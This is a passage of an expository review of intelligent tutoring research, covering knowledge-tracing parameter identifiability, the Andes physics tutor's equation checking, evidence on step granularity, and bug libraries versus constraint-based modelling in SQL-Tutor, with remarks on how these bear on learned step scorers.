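| Reading Tutor | 0.01 | 0.53 | 53% | 79% | 62% |

The three curves coincide on a graph of average success. But under the Knowledge parameters, more than half of the students knew the skill from the start. Under the Reading Tutor parameters, almost none did, and their early success came from guessing or lenient marking.

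The difference affects teaching. Beck and Chang calculate that students would need 24 practice opportunities to reach mastery under the Knowledge parameters and 32 under the Reading Tutor ones. (The equations as usually written give 21 and 29, but the gap of eight is the same.) The Cognitive Tutors' fitting software capped the guess rate at 0.30, which excludes the Reading Tutor set but still leaves the other two to choose between.

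Van de Sande explains algebraically why the curves coincide. After n earlier opportunities, the average share of students who still don't know the skill is (1 − prior)(1 − T)ⁿ. Putting this into the prediction equation gives:

Average chance of a right step = 1 − S − A(1 − T)ⁿ, where A = (1 − S − G)(1 − prior)

The prior and the guess rate appear only inside A, so a higher guess rate can offset a lower prior. For Beck and Chang's three sets, A is 0.418, 0.416 and 0.416. We can determine S, T and A from an average curve, but not the prior and guess rate separately, however much data we average.

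### What the order of right and wrong steps adds

A tutor records each student's steps in order, which gives it more information than an average curve does. *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2017) argues that Beck and Chang had not found a true identifiability problem. It uses an existing result about hidden Markov models to show that, under mild conditions, different BKT parameters give different predictions about students' responses.

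The first two steps are enough to illustrate this with Beck and Chang's parameters. These figures again come from the BKT equations:

| Parameter set | Chance of a right second step, after a right first step | After a wrong first step | Average over all students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Guess | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Reading Tutor | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The Knowledge parameters allow no guessing, so one right step proves that the student knows the skill, and only a slip can make the next step wrong. Under the Reading Tutor parameters, hardly anyone knows the skill yet, so the first result gives almost no information about the second. Out of 1,000 students, about 505 would get both steps right under the Knowledge parameters, 395 under the Guess parameters and 309 under the Reading Tutor parameters. A researcher with 1,000 records could easily tell the three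 sets of parameters apart.

Van de Sande reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. The guess rate enters the update for a right step differently from the update for a wrong one, so if the data contain both kinds of step, changes in the other parameters cannot compensate for a change in the guess rate. He recommends fitting BKT by maximum likelihood, which finds the parameters that make the observed sequences most probable. Fitting by comparing averages across students discards the information in the order of the steps.

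This answers the argument about the three parameter sets, but it doesn't solve the practical problem Beck and Chang had. Their data came from 360 children, mostly aged six to eight, who read about 1.95 million words with the Reading Tutor. They treated each of 3,532 distinct words as a skill and fitted BKT with expectation-maximization, a standard way of searching for maximum-likelihood parameters. For 918 of the words, about a quarter, the fitted learning rate was 0.002 or less. At the fitted rates, a typical child would have needed 302 encounters to master "bought", 5,306 for "Rome" and 22,313 for "twist".

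Beck and Chang then added prior distributions, which pull each parameter towards values they considered plausible unless the data strongly support other values. The three words now took 24, 16 and 15 encounters. The estimates of what children already knew also made more sense. Children should start out knowing common words better than rare ones, and a word's frequency in English now accounted for 16% of the variation in those estimates, up from 1%.

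Predictions on new students barely improved in Beck and Chang's study, where AUC rose from 0.614 to 0.620. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen right response higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. A researcher who looked only at AUC would have had little reason to prefer the sensible parameters to the absurd ones.

Beck and Chang concluded that more data would not help, but Doroudi and Brunskill's result suggests that it should if students learn the way BKT assumes and the search finds the best parameters. Lenient marking probably made the Reading Tutor a hard case, because a right verdict was weak evidence of knowledge and the order of verdicts therefore carried less information.

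### Parameters that fit but make little sense

The best-fitting parameters sometimes contradict their meaning in BKT. Van de Sande explains that Baker, Corbett and Aleven (2008) called a model "empirically degenerate" if a right step failed to raise the estimate of knowledge. This happens when the guess and slip rates add up to more than 1. For instance, with a guess rate of 0.6 and a slip rate of 0.5, students who don't know the rule get 60% of steps right and students who do know it get 50%, so each right step counts as evidence of ignorance. Baker, Corbett and Aleven required both rates to be below 0.5 because higher values made no sense as guesses or slips.

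Van de Sande finds that the learning rate must also be below 1 − S/(1 − G). Otherwise, a long run of errors will drive the estimate towards certainty that the student knows the rule. A guess rate (G) of 0.3 and a slip rate (S) of 0.4 are both below 0.5, but the learning rate must then be below about 0.43. With a learning rate of 0.5, one wrong step would raise the estimate from 0.50 to 0.68.

These bounds rule out nonsensical updates, but parameters within them can still be badly wrong. In their 2017 paper, Doroudi and Brunskill show that fitting BKT to students who learn in some other way can produce degenerate parameters. In 2019, they simulated students whose chance of success rose a little with each opportunity, without a sudden change from not knowing to knowing. When they fitted BKT to 200 such students, with 20 opportunities each, the slip rates were between 0.41 and 0.45, which satisfies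 all the limits above. Students in BKT's "learned" state would therefore get only 55 to 59% of steps right.

The error also affected decisions about mastery. When these models put the probability of knowledge at 0.95, the simulated students' average chance of a right step was between 45 and 60%, depending on how fast they learned and which fitted model the tutor used. A likely reason is that the data contained little skilled work. After 20 opportunities, a slow learner of average ability would still get only 27% of steps right, and a fast one 50%. With only two states available, the fitted "learned" state represented the higher success rates in the data, even though these were mediocre.

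Even when every student learns in BKT's all-or-nothing way, one set of parameters may not suit them all. Doroudi and Brunskill also simulated slow and fast learners, with learning rates of 0.05 and 0.3. A model fitted to an equal mixture of the two had a learning rate of 0.096. It wrongly classified 5.5% of the slow learners and 0.3% of the fast ones as having reached mastery. Using the correct parameters for each group changed these figures to 3.0% and 2.0%.

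*Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability* analyzes two years of data from 8,549 students using mathematics software. On average, BKT predicted the answers of weaker and stronger readers equally well, but its predictions for some skills were biased by reading level, and overall accuracy did not show which skills.

### Putting a range on the parameters

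Most BKT software gives a single best value for each parameter. *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles* (2024) warns that the usual search can stop at a local optimum, and sets out limits on the parameters to prevent degenerate results. StanBKT, software by Pradhan and colleagues, estimates a distribution for each parameter rather than a single value, so researchers can see how uncertain it is. Pradhan and colleagues still restrict guess and slip to between 0 and 0.5 because they doubt that prior distributions alone can prevent degenerate solutions. They also continue to describe identifiability as a known weakness of BKT, nine years after Doroudi and Brunskill's reply.

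In a worked example, they simulated 100 students on 30 problems, deleted a fifth of the responses at random, and fitted the model to the rest. This version of BKT includes forgetting:

| Parameter | True value | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.40 | 0.452 | 0.055 |
| Learning rate | 0.04 | 0.047 | 0.007 |
| Forgetting rate | 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Guess rate | 0.10 | 0.091 | 0.011 |
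| Slip rate | 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.006 |

The estimates are all roughly right, which supports the view that sequences of steps can separate the parameters. But the estimate for forgetting was too high and the one for slips too low, each by more than two standard deviations. An error from a student who used to know the rule can be either a slip or a sign of forgetting, so a higher forgetting rate can partly make up for a lower slip rate. The deleted responses may also have contributed, because they left more time for students to learn or forget between recorded steps. This was also an easy test, because the simulated students learned exactly as the model assumes. If real students learn differently, the estimates could be wrong even when their ranges are narrow.

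Other researchers have concentrated on prediction. *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* describes extensions of BKT that came within 0.04 AUC of the best available models on seven of eight datasets. Neural networks often predict better than standard BKT, but Pradhan and colleagues note that adding forgetting to BKT narrows the gap on several datasets, and that the networks offer little insight into how a student learns. Better prediction helps a tutor choose the next problem, but Beck and Chang's reading data show that it may be weak evidence that the estimate of knowledge is sensible.

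We should therefore expect that a learned scorer can predict which solutions will reach the right answer and still be a poor guide to whether their steps are sound, especially if its training labels come from whether sampled completions succeed. Checking this would require separate evidence about the steps, much as the programming tutor's researchers needed tests outside the tutor.

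## The Andes physics tutor: how large a step should be

Andes was a homework tutor for introductory physics that let students choose how much reasoning to put into each step, whereas the LISP tutor judged every symbol. Andes students could write each inference on its own line or combine several in one equation, and they could write the equations in almost any order. *The Andes Physics Tutoring System* (VanLehn, Lynch and colleagues, 2005) describes a program meant to replace only pencil and paper, so instructors at the US Naval Academy kept their textbook, lectures and choice of problems.

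The first version of Andes also used Bayesian networks to estimate whether a student had mastered each physics rule. The estimates were accurate, but no decisions depended on them because the instructors assigned the homework and set the pace. The second version dropped the networks and kept the hints and the verdicts on steps.

### Checking an equation against the solved problem

A student using Andes draws vectors and coordinate axes, defines variables in dialogue boxes and types equations. Each entry turns green if Andes accepts it and red if it doesn't. The student must define a variable before using it, but can otherwise work in any order. The student can also press a button to have Andes do the algebra.

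The first version of Andes recognised combined equations by computing in advance every combination a student might write. This became infeasible as the problems grew more numerous and complex. The physicist Joel Shapiro found a much simpler check. Andes solves each problem beforehand and stores the final value of every variable. When a student enters an equation, the program checks its grammar and units, substitutes the stored values, and tests whether the two sides are equal, without trying to reconstruct the student's reasoning.

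In the ticket problem, the stored value would be x = 6. The wrong line 5x = 20 fails because 5 × 6 is 30. The valid but unusual line 3x − 18 = 0 passes. Andes therefore recognises valid equations whichever route the student takes, but only for problems it has already solved.

### A car on a driveway

One Andes problem concerns a 2,000 kg car that starts from rest and rolls 20 metres down a driveway with a slope of 20 degrees. The student has to find its final speed, ignoring friction. With an axis that points up the slope, one solution goes like this:

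1. The car's weight is W = mg = 2,000 × 9.8 = 19,600 newtons.
2. The part of the weight that acts along the slope is Wₓ = −W sin 20° = −6,704 newtons. The minus sign means downhill.
3. Newton's second law along the slope is Wₓ = maₓ, so aₓ = −3.352 metres per second squared, and the size of the acceleration is a = 3.352.
4. For constant acceleration over a distance d, v² − u² = 2ad, where u is the starting speed and v the final speed. Here u = 0, so v² = 134.1 and v is about 11.6 metres per second.

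The table applies the check to four equations a student might enter. N is the force with which the driveway pushes on the car.

| Student's equation | Left side | Right side | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ma = W sin 20° | 6,704 | 6,704 | Green |
| ma = W cos 20° | 6,704 | 18,418 | Red |
| N = W cos 20° | 18,418 | 18,418 | Green |
| v² + u² = 2ad | 134.1 | 134.1 | Green |

The equation ma = W sin 20° combines Newton's second law with two conversions from signed components to magnitudes. Andes accepts it but warns the student and takes off marks, because its designers wanted students to write a major principle by itself the first time they used it.

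The equation for N is true but doesn't help, because it describes the balance of forces perpendicular to the slope, which doesn't affect the car's speed when there is no friction. A student could enter many equations like this, all marked green, and be no closer to the answer.

VanLehn and colleagues note that a "correct" step can mean one that is valid, or one that is valid and also part of a solution. Andes applies the looser standard to equations and the stricter one to definitions. In a circuit problem, Andes marks a definition of the battery's mass red, even though the battery has a mass. The stricter standard saves time by keeping students off dead ends, but students who never meet a dead end in homework may first have to cope with one in an exam. VanLehn and colleagues knew of no experiment that had compared the two standards.

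The last equation in the table has a sign error, which the check misses because u is zero. Such false positives seem to have been rare. Shapiro reviewed 5,766 solutions from autumn 2001 and found one equation that Andes had accepted and a human grader would have marked wrong. The check also produced some false negatives by design. A student who typed −6,704 for Wₓ would see it turn red, because Andes required about nine digits. This pushed students to write equations in symbols, which show the physics more clearly.

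Shapiro proved that a student can derive any equation that passes the check from the physical principles and the given values. Together, these determine every variable's value. Substituting those values into the student's equation gives a true statement about numbers, and replacing the numbers with the corresponding variables gives back the equation. But this derivation requires solving the problem first. A green equation is therefore true in the problem, whether or not the student could have justified it from the lines above. In the earlier notation for step scorers, the verdict depends on the problem q and the current step sₜ, but hardly at all on the steps in between.

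### A separate check for progress

To suggest a next step, Andes has to determine how much of the solution the student has already covered, and one equation may cover several planned steps. To do this, Shapiro's method rewrites each equation as an expression that equals zero, then calculates how fast the expression changes as each variable moves away from its solved value. The list of these rates is called the gradient. If the gradient of the student's equation is a weighted sum of the gradients of some planned equations, the method treats the student's equation as a combination of them.

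Suppose the student writes Wₓ = −mg sin 20°:

| Equation | Rates of change for m, g, W and Wₓ |
|---|---|
| A (planned): Wₓ + W sin 20° = 0 | 0, 0, 0.342, 1 |
| B (planned): W − mg = 0 | −9.8, −2,000, 1, 0 |
| Student's: Wₓ + mg sin 20° = 0 | 3.352, 684, 0, 1 |

The student's row equals A minus 0.342 times B, so Andes marks both planned steps as done. The equation for N would pass the check for correctness but earn no credit for progress, because no equation in the plan for this problem contains N.

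Choosing the next step to suggest was harder than recording the finished ones. The first version of Andes tried to infer the student's plan and give a hint that fitted it. VanLehn and colleagues asked three physics instructors to write the hints they would have given on 40 occasions when students had asked what to do next. The instructors agreed on which step to suggest in only 21 cases, and Andes had suggested the same step in 3 of those. The instructors thought that many of the students had no coherent plan to recognise. The second version mostly ignored the student's apparent plan and suggested the first unfinished step in the instructors' own plan.

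Another tutor, Pyrenees, required students to choose a quantity to find, apply a principle that contained it, and add any new unknowns to the list of things to find. VanLehn reports in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors* that students who learned probability with Pyrenees scored 1.17 standard deviations higher on a test than students who used Andes. Both groups then learned physics with Andes, and the Pyrenees group finished 1.28 standard deviations ahead, though it already led by 0.69 before the physics lessons. This suggests that students gain from learning which true equations are worth writing. However, Pyrenees taught the strategy as well as enforcing it, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of enforcing it.

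### The Naval Academy evaluations

Every autumn from 1999 to 2003, some sections of the academy's physics course did their homework with Andes, and others did similar homework on paper. Both groups took the same hour-long exams, with about four problems each and marks for working as well as answers. The researchers did not assign students at random, and instructors who had helped design the tutor taught the Andes sections. However, the two groups had similar grades and a similar mix of majors.

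Andes students scored higher than the paper group in all five years. The effect sizes (the difference in average scores divided by the paper group's standard deviation) were 0.21, 0.92, 0.52, 0.44 and 0.60. VanLehn and colleagues give an overall figure of 0.61, which excludes 1999, when Andes had few physics problems and some bugs.

The separate marks for each part of the exam show where the advantage came from:

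| Part of the exam mark | Weight | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing vectors and axes | 30% | 1.21 |
| Defining variables | 20% | 0.69 |
| Writing equations | 40% | 0.11 |
| Final answers | 10% | −0.08 |

Students improved most at what Andes forced them to do, but they were no more likely to reach the right answer. The result was somewhat better on the 2003 final exam, which had about 50 multiple-choice questions. After an adjustment for grades and majors, the 89 Andes students scored 0.25 standard deviations higher than the other 823. The difference was statistically reliable only for students outside science and engineering, for whom the effect size was 0.52.

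These results support Andes as a package but provide little evidence about the best step size. The package included hints and an equation solver, and the instructors handed back any Andes homework that still contained errors. The paper group probably left more mistakes uncorrected.

### Levelling off at the step

Many researchers expected tutoring to improve steadily as the interaction became finer-grained. This was reasonable, because when each verdict covers less reasoning, a student has less to search for a mistake. VanLehn (2011) tested the expectation by reviewing experiments on human and computer tutoring, excluding studies for which he could not compute an effect size.

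The review sorted computer tutors by the size of the interaction. VanLehn (2012), in *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning*, defines the categories. Answer-based tutors give feedback and hints on short answers, and step-based tutors, such as Andes, give them on the steps students normally write. Substep-based tutors can also discuss the reasoning behind a step. The review's averages were:

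| Comparison | Number of effects | Average effect size | Share statistically reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based against no tutoring | 165 | 0.31 | 40% |
| Step-based against no tutoring | 28 | 0.76 | 68% |
| Substep-based against no tutoring | 26 | 0.40 | 54% |
| Human against no tutoring | 10 | 0.79 | 80% |
| Step-based against answer-based | 2 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Substep-based against answer-based | 6 | 0.32 | 33% |
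| Human against answer-based | 1 | −0.04 | 0% |
| Substep-based against step-based | 11 | 0.16 | 0% |
| Human against step-based | 10 | 0.21 | 30% |
| Human against substep-based | 5 | −0.12 | 0% |

VanLehn concludes that the benefit rises from no tutoring to answer-based tutoring to step-based tutoring, and then levels off. The effects measured against no tutoring, 0.40 for substep tutoring and 0.76 for step-based tutoring, are not directly comparable because they come from different sets of experiments, with different subjects and students. Experiments that compared the two directly found a small average advantage for substeps, but none of the 11 differences was reliable. Human tutors also had a small average advantage over step-based systems. The evidence therefore rules out the large gains people had expected from finer interaction, but not small ones.

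The claim that step-based tutors work better than answer-based ones has less direct support than the first two rows suggest. Only two effects come from direct comparisons, and only one of those was reliable. Their average of 0.40 is at least close to 0.45, the difference between the two kinds of tutor when each is compared with no tutoring.

### What happens below the step

*When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) reports seven experiments on whether discussing the reasoning behind a step helps students learn. Students wrote short essays on questions such as whether the earth exerts a force on the sun. Each idea that a good essay needed counted as a step. Students who left out an idea or got it wrong either discussed it with a human tutor by typing, discussed it with one of two computer programs, or read an explanation with the same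 content. Another group only read a textbook.

LearnLab's *Interaction plateau*, a summary from a Pittsburgh education research centre, reports that in the first two experiments all the tutored groups learned about equally well and beat the textbook group by about one standard deviation. Dialogue had a clear advantage only when students who had never taken college physics used material meant for students who had. The advantage disappeared once the researchers rewrote the material for beginners.

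LearnLab's explanation is that good instructors put steps close enough together for most students to work out the reasoning between them. Help with that reasoning then adds little, unless the gap is too wide for the student. On this account, the right step size depends on the student as well as the subject.

These experiments mainly varied the conversation that followed a faulty step. They did not give students verdicts on smaller and smaller pieces of the essay, so they are only indirect evidence about granularity.

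Finer steps can also take up time. In *The Interaction Plateau*, Hausmann, van de Sande and VanLehn gave 21 students 45 minutes with a human tutor, the full version of Andes, or a version that checked only answers. They expected the first two groups to tie and the third to do worse. Instead, the students with full Andes gained least on a multiple-choice test, though the difference from the human-tutored group could easily have been chance. These students also attempted fewer problems, and the researchers suspected this was because they needed time to learn the interface.

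Fine-grained interaction has worked better when the tutor's questions were chosen carefully. Cordillera, a physics tutor that converses in ordinary language, asked questions about concepts between some of the steps. VanLehn reports that its students scored 0.50 standard deviations higher on conceptual problems than students who used Andes and reflected on the concepts afterwards. The two groups did not differ on quantitative problems. In another experiment, Cordillera used reinforcement learning to decide when to ask for a step and when to explain it. Students learned 0.84 standard deviations more with the resulting rules than with random choices. Both versions could ask or explain at the same points, so the gain came from better choices and not from smaller steps.

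### Changing the step size as skill grows

The best step size might also change as a student improves. One design principle that Anderson and colleagues drew from the ACT theory was to make the unit of instruction larger as students practise. According to the theory, people merge rules they often use together, so that one mental step replaces several. When solving an equation, a beginner might subtract on one line and divide on the next, while a practised student does both at once. A tutor that still required both lines would be checking steps the student no longer took.

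The researchers tried this only once, in their early algebra tutor, and report that it was "not notably successful". They blame mistaken ideas about the role of the interface, so the failure may have had more to do with that tutor's interface than with the principle.

Other evidence casts doubt on a simple progression from small steps to large ones. VanLehn and colleagues cite research in which professional mathematicians took somewhat smaller steps than students when solving equations, and suggest that small steps help experts avoid slips. Zhou, Yang and Chi (2019), in *Big, Little, or Both?*, studied a probability tutor that chose at random between showing students how to do something and asking them to do it. The tutor made this choice once per problem for some students, at each step for others, and at both levels for a third group. Test scores among the 302 students did not differ overall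 between the groups. When the researchers divided the students by prior skill, the strongest did better with choices at each step than with choices per problem, and the weakest did the reverse. The mixture worked well for both. The researchers made this split partly by pooling four years of studies, and the tutor's choices concerned who does a step, not how much work is judged at once. Still, the result suggests that no single level of detail suits everyone.

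Splitting solutions into smaller steps will probably help learned scorers until each step is short enough to locate a mistake, but splitting them further will probably add little. A scorer that judges only correctness will probably also give high scores to correct steps that don't lead towards the answer, so progress will need a separate check.

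## SQL-Tutor and bug libraries: when the rules do not cover a step

Andes could test an unfamiliar equation by substituting the values from its own solution to the problem. Many subjects offer no such test, so the designers of other tutors had to write down in advance what students might do. Some tried to list the mistakes. The designers of SQL-Tutor, which teaches students to write database queries, instead listed properties that every correct answer should have. Neither kind of list is ever complete, and the tutor still has to respond to steps it doesn't cover.

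### Lists of children's errors

Suppose a child works out 324 − 65 and writes 341. The child has subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so 5 − 4 gives 1, 6 − 2 gives 4, and the 3 stays. Another child might borrow but forget to reduce the column borrowed from, and get 369. The right answer is 259. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton published an analysis that treated subtraction errors like these as the products of faulty procedures, or "bugs". *Constraint-Based Modeling* (Ohlsson, 2015) describes the hope behind the "bug libraries" that followed, which was that a tutor could identify a child's bug and respond to it, for example by asking the second child what happens to a number when you borrow from it.

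The libraries explained many errors but missed a good share. Young and O'Shea (1981) wrote production rules for correct subtraction, then removed individual rules or added rules from other kinds of arithmetic. On more than 1,500 problems done by ten-year-olds, these changes accounted for about two-thirds of the errors, not counting mistakes in number facts such as 13 − 6 = 8. The LISP tutor's buggy rules accounted for about 80%.

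A bug library that fits one group of students may also fit another badly. Mitrovic, Koedinger and Martin (2003), in *A Comparative Analysis of Cognitive Tutoring and Constraint-Based Modeling*, cite Payne and Squibb's 1990 test of algebra error rules across schools as evidence that bug libraries transfer poorly. VanLehn found that even a single child could show one subtraction bug on one test and a different one on the next. Ohlsson adds that Ben-Zeev and Ronald later found that the stability of bugs depends on how abstractly researchers describe them. For instance, a child might always go wrong when borrowing, but not always in the same way.

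Working on a screen can change which errors children make. *Diagnosis can Help in Intelligent Tutoring* (Nicolson, 1992) describes SUMIT, an arithmetic tutor that could diagnose up to 20 bugs for each operation. The most common subtraction bug arose halfway through borrowing. In 83 − 24, the child should first reduce the 8 to 7, but some children subtracted the 2 from the 8 and entered 6. This error seemed to occur only on the computer, so a library compiled from written work would have missed it.

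### Whether diagnosing the error improved teaching

In *Studies of diagnosis and remediation with high school algebra students*, Sleeman, Kelly and colleagues (1989) questioned whether identifying a student's specific error was worthwhile. Nicolson reports that they compared two ways for human tutors to help students with linear algebra problems. In one, the tutor identified the type of error and explained why it was wrong. In the other, the tutor ignored the type of error and explained the correct procedure again. The two groups did equally well, and both did better than students who got no help. Sleeman and colleagues concluded that conventional teaching software would be as effective as an intelligent tutor when the teaching was mainly about rules and procedures.

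Nicolson's own experiment was more favourable to diagnosis. Two matched groups of nine-year-olds from one class each had two 30-minute subtraction sessions with SUMIT, one group with diagnostic messages and the other without. Scores rose by 0.75 standard deviations with diagnosis and 0.30 without, but the difference was not statistically significant. The diagnostic group got rid of significantly more bugs, though a few children with low starting scores accounted for most of this.

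The two studies also used different comparison groups. Sleeman's students always got an explanation of the correct method. Children using SUMIT without diagnosis were told to try again, and saw the correct method only if they asked for help or made three errors on a sum. Nicolson's result may therefore show the value of prompt advice of any kind. Together with the LISP tutor's experiment on explanations, these studies give little reason to think that a tutor needs a large bug library to teach a procedure well.

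### Constraints instead of a list of errors

The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson proposed constraint-based modelling in 1992, partly to avoid having to compile bug libraries. The idea is that correct solutions may differ in many ways but all obey the principles of the subject. Each constraint has a relevance condition, which specifies the solutions it applies to, and a satisfaction condition, which specifies what must be true of them.

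*A Comparison of Model-Tracing and Constraint-Based Intelligent Tutoring Paradigms* (Kodaganallur, Weitz and Rosenthal, 2005) gives an example of a constraint from Ohlsson's work with Rees. The constraint is relevant when a student answers x/d₁ + y/d₂ with (x + y)/d, and it is satisfied only if d, d₁ and d₂ are all equal. A student who writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 therefore violates it, whether the 5 came from adding the denominators or from a guess.

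Let Rᵢ and Sᵢ be the relevance and satisfaction conditions of constraint i. The verdict on a solution is then:

v = wrong if Rᵢ is true and Sᵢ is false for at least one i, and right otherwise

Antonija Mitrovic, a computer scientist at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, began building SQL-Tutor on this principle at the end of 1995. *Implementing CBM* (Mitrovic and Ohlsson, 2015) explains that some constraints check a query's syntax, while others compare the query's meaning with one stored correct solution. No constraint refers to a particular exercise, so an author can add an exercise by supplying its text and one solution. The tutor had 400 constraints at its first evaluation in 1998 and more than 700 by 2015.

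The constraints also serve as units of knowledge, much as production rules did in the LISP tutor. In the 1998 study, a student's chance of violating a constraint fell smoothly with the number of times it had been relevant. Mitrovic and Ohlsson count 16 studies that support the tutor's effectiveness. Two of the earlier ones reported gains of about 0.75 and 0.50 standard deviations. Kodaganallur and colleagues point out that both compared volunteers with students who had chosen not to use the tutor, without comparing the groups' earlier performance.

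### A query for recent comedies

Suppose a database has a table called film, with columns for title, year and genre. An exercise asks for the titles of comedies made after 1990, and the author has stored this solution:

SELECT title FROM film WHERE year > 1990 AND genre = 'comedy'

SELECT names the column to show, FROM names the table, and WHERE gives the conditions a film must meet. Here are three constraints, invented for this example and simpler than the tutor's own:

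| Constraint | Relevant if | Satisfied if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The query has a WHERE clause | Every column in that clause belongs to a table named after FROM |
| 2 | The stored solution has a condition that a column is greater than a whole number n | The query has a condition that the same column is > n or >= n + 1 |
| 3 | The stored solution has a condition that a column equals some text | The query has the same condition |

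Now suppose that four students get everything right up to the WHERE clause, which they write in different ways:

| WHERE clause | Correct? | Constraint violated | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| year >= 1991 AND genre = 'comedy' | Yes | None | Accepted |
| year > 1990 | No | 3 | Rejected |
| year > 1990 OR genre = 'comedy' | No | None | Accepted |
| NOT (year <= 1990) AND genre = 'comedy' | Yes | 2 | Rejected |

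The first query differs from the stored solution but returns the same films, because years are whole numbers. The query with OR also returns old comedies and recent dramas. It passes because no constraint checks the word that joins the two conditions. A fourth constraint could fix this by requiring that, when the stored solution joins two conditions with AND and the query contains both, the query also joins them with AND.

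The query with NOT fails for the opposite reason. Constraint 2 allows only two ways of writing the condition, and the author did not think of a third. The constraint on fractions has the same weakness. A student who wrote 1/3 + 1/6 = 2/4 would be right but would violate the constraint because the denominators differ.

When Kodaganallur and colleagues, who had experience teaching databases, tried SQL-Tutor, it accepted two incorrect queries, one with OR in place of AND and another that joined two tables on the wrong field. It also rejected a correct query that they thought a student might well write. When they typed double quotation marks instead of single ones, they got six error messages for one mistake. They weren't trying to trick the tutor, but they used it only briefly and give no error rate, so these cases don't show how often such errors occur.

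### Opposite defaults for an unfamiliar step

Mitrovic and colleagues call model tracing's default for an unmatched step "guilty until proven innocent" and that of constraint-based modelling "innocent until proven guilty". The default determines what happens when an author has left something out:

| | Model tracing | Constraint-based modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict if nothing matches | Wrong | Right |
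| Result of a missing correct rule or constraint | Rejects a good step (false negative) | Accepts a bad solution (false positive) |
| Result of a badly written one | May accept a bad step, if the rule is too broad | May reject a good solution, if the constraint is too strict |
| Effect of adding more | Accepts more | Rejects more |

A model-tracing tutor with no rules would reject everything, whereas a constraint-based tutor with no constraints would accept everything. Adding rules to the first and constraints to the second therefore corrects opposite errors. Both need repeated testing with students to find the missing rules or constraints.

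Which default works better depends partly on how many unfamiliar solutions are correct. Rejection suited the LISP tutor, where only about 5% of unrecognised programs worked. Database design is more open-ended, and Mitrovic and colleagues doubt that an author can realistically model every solution in such subjects. A tutor that rejected every unfamiliar design might mark a lot of good work wrong. Rejecting correct work (a false negative) can also stop a student who was on the right track, while accepting a mistake (a false positive) leaves it uncorrected.

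Another advantage of model tracing is that the tutor can easily detect when a step matches no rule. It can then give a neutral response or save the step for an author to inspect. In a constraint-based tutor, a student whose solution violates no constraints sees the same acceptance whether the solution passed fifty relevant constraints or hardly any applied to it.

### Building the same tutor in two ways

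Mitrovic, Koedinger and Martin came from both the constraint-based and model-tracing traditions, and compared them by rebuilding part of KERMIT, a constraint-based tutor in which students drew diagrams to plan a database. In one exercise, the diagram had to show students, the halls where they live, and the name or number that identifies each. Koedinger spent about 20 hours writing 25 production rules for a model-tracing version. KERMIT's 23 corresponding constraints covered more of the subject because they also handled more complicated attributes.

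The larger difference was in preparing the exercises. For KERMIT, an author stored a correct diagram and tagged the phrases in the text that matched parts of it. For the model-tracing version, an author had to describe the meaning of every relevant word and any background knowledge that the text left out. In return, this version could suggest a next step to a student who was stuck, whereas KERMIT could only comment on errors. Mitrovic and colleagues conclude that constraint-based tutors tend to be easier to build and model-tracing tutors tend to give more specific advice, but that authors can trade one advantage for the other. They did not test whether students learned more from either version.

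Kodaganallur and colleagues, who belonged to neither research group, built two tutors for a topic in statistics. Students had to decide from a sample whether, for example, the average household income in an area was above $78,000. The constraint-based tutor had 43 constraints and the model-tracing tutor had 76 rules. The developers estimated the work in person-days, counting the parts that the second tutor reused from the first:

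| Task | Constraint-based | Model-tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the problem | 5 | 6 |
| Building the interface | 60 | 65 |
| Building the program that checks constraints | 60 | – |
| Writing constraints or rules | 18 | 120 |
| Total | 143 | 191 |

The 120 days include learning to use JESS, the software that ran the rules. Apart from that, the developers thought that a constraint took about as long to write as the corresponding rules, and that the extra work was in the rules for planning a solution. The 60 days spent on the constraint checker would not recur either, because the checker could run other tutors. The table is therefore a better guide to how long a first attempt takes than to how long either method would take an experienced team.

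The project also showed that constraints need enough information from students' work to check. A statistical test ends in either rejecting the hypothesis or not rejecting it, and a constraint can do little more with a wrong conclusion than mark it wrong. The developers had to make students enter the intermediate values too, and ended up with 20 variables to check. They argue that constraint-based tutoring suits subjects such as SQL, where the answer contains a lot of information, whereas Mitrovic and colleagues had described the method as neutral between subjects.

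Some constraints turned out to be unnecessary. One prohibited students from entering a value for the t statistic after choosing the z statistic. When the developers wrote the production rules, they could not think of any likely reasoning that would lead a student to break this constraint or others like it. They had written 12 such constraints by listing inconsistent combinations of values, without asking which ones students might produce.

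### The dispute over "buggy constraints"

Students often calculate the standard deviation of a sample by dividing by n, the number of observations, instead of n − 1. A constraint that requires the correct value will catch this error but can't explain it. Kodaganallur and colleagues therefore added what they called a "buggy constraint", which prohibited the specific value that comes from dividing by n and had its own message. They argued that a constraint-based tutor needs a list of errors after all to give the same help as a model-tracing tutor.

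Mitrovic and Ohlsson objected in *A Critique of Kodaganallur, Weitz and Rosenthal* (2006), and in 2015 they still called it a misconception that buggy constraints are needed. They believed that constraints should represent correct knowledge of the task. In *An Assessment of Constraint-Based Tutors*, Kodaganallur, Weitz and Rosenthal rejected the critique and extended their criticism to constraint-based modelling in general.

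A tutor needs some representation of a specific misconception to explain it, but a step scorer only has to separate right from wrong, so it doesn't need one. For example, a student who divides by n has already violated the constraint on the correct value. Adding a constraint for that error changes the feedback message but not whether the step is marked wrong. Buggy rules had the same effect in the LISP tutor. Sleeman's results also suggest that the extra explanation may not always be worth writing.

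### The cost of covering more steps

Authors could reduce the gaps by writing more rules, but this was expensive, at 200 to 300 hours of work for each hour of teaching, a figure Aleven also cites. Choksey (2004), in *Developing an Affordable Authoring Tool For Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, puts the cost of a widely used mathematics tutor at $15 million for about 72 hours of teaching, or roughly $208,000 an hour.

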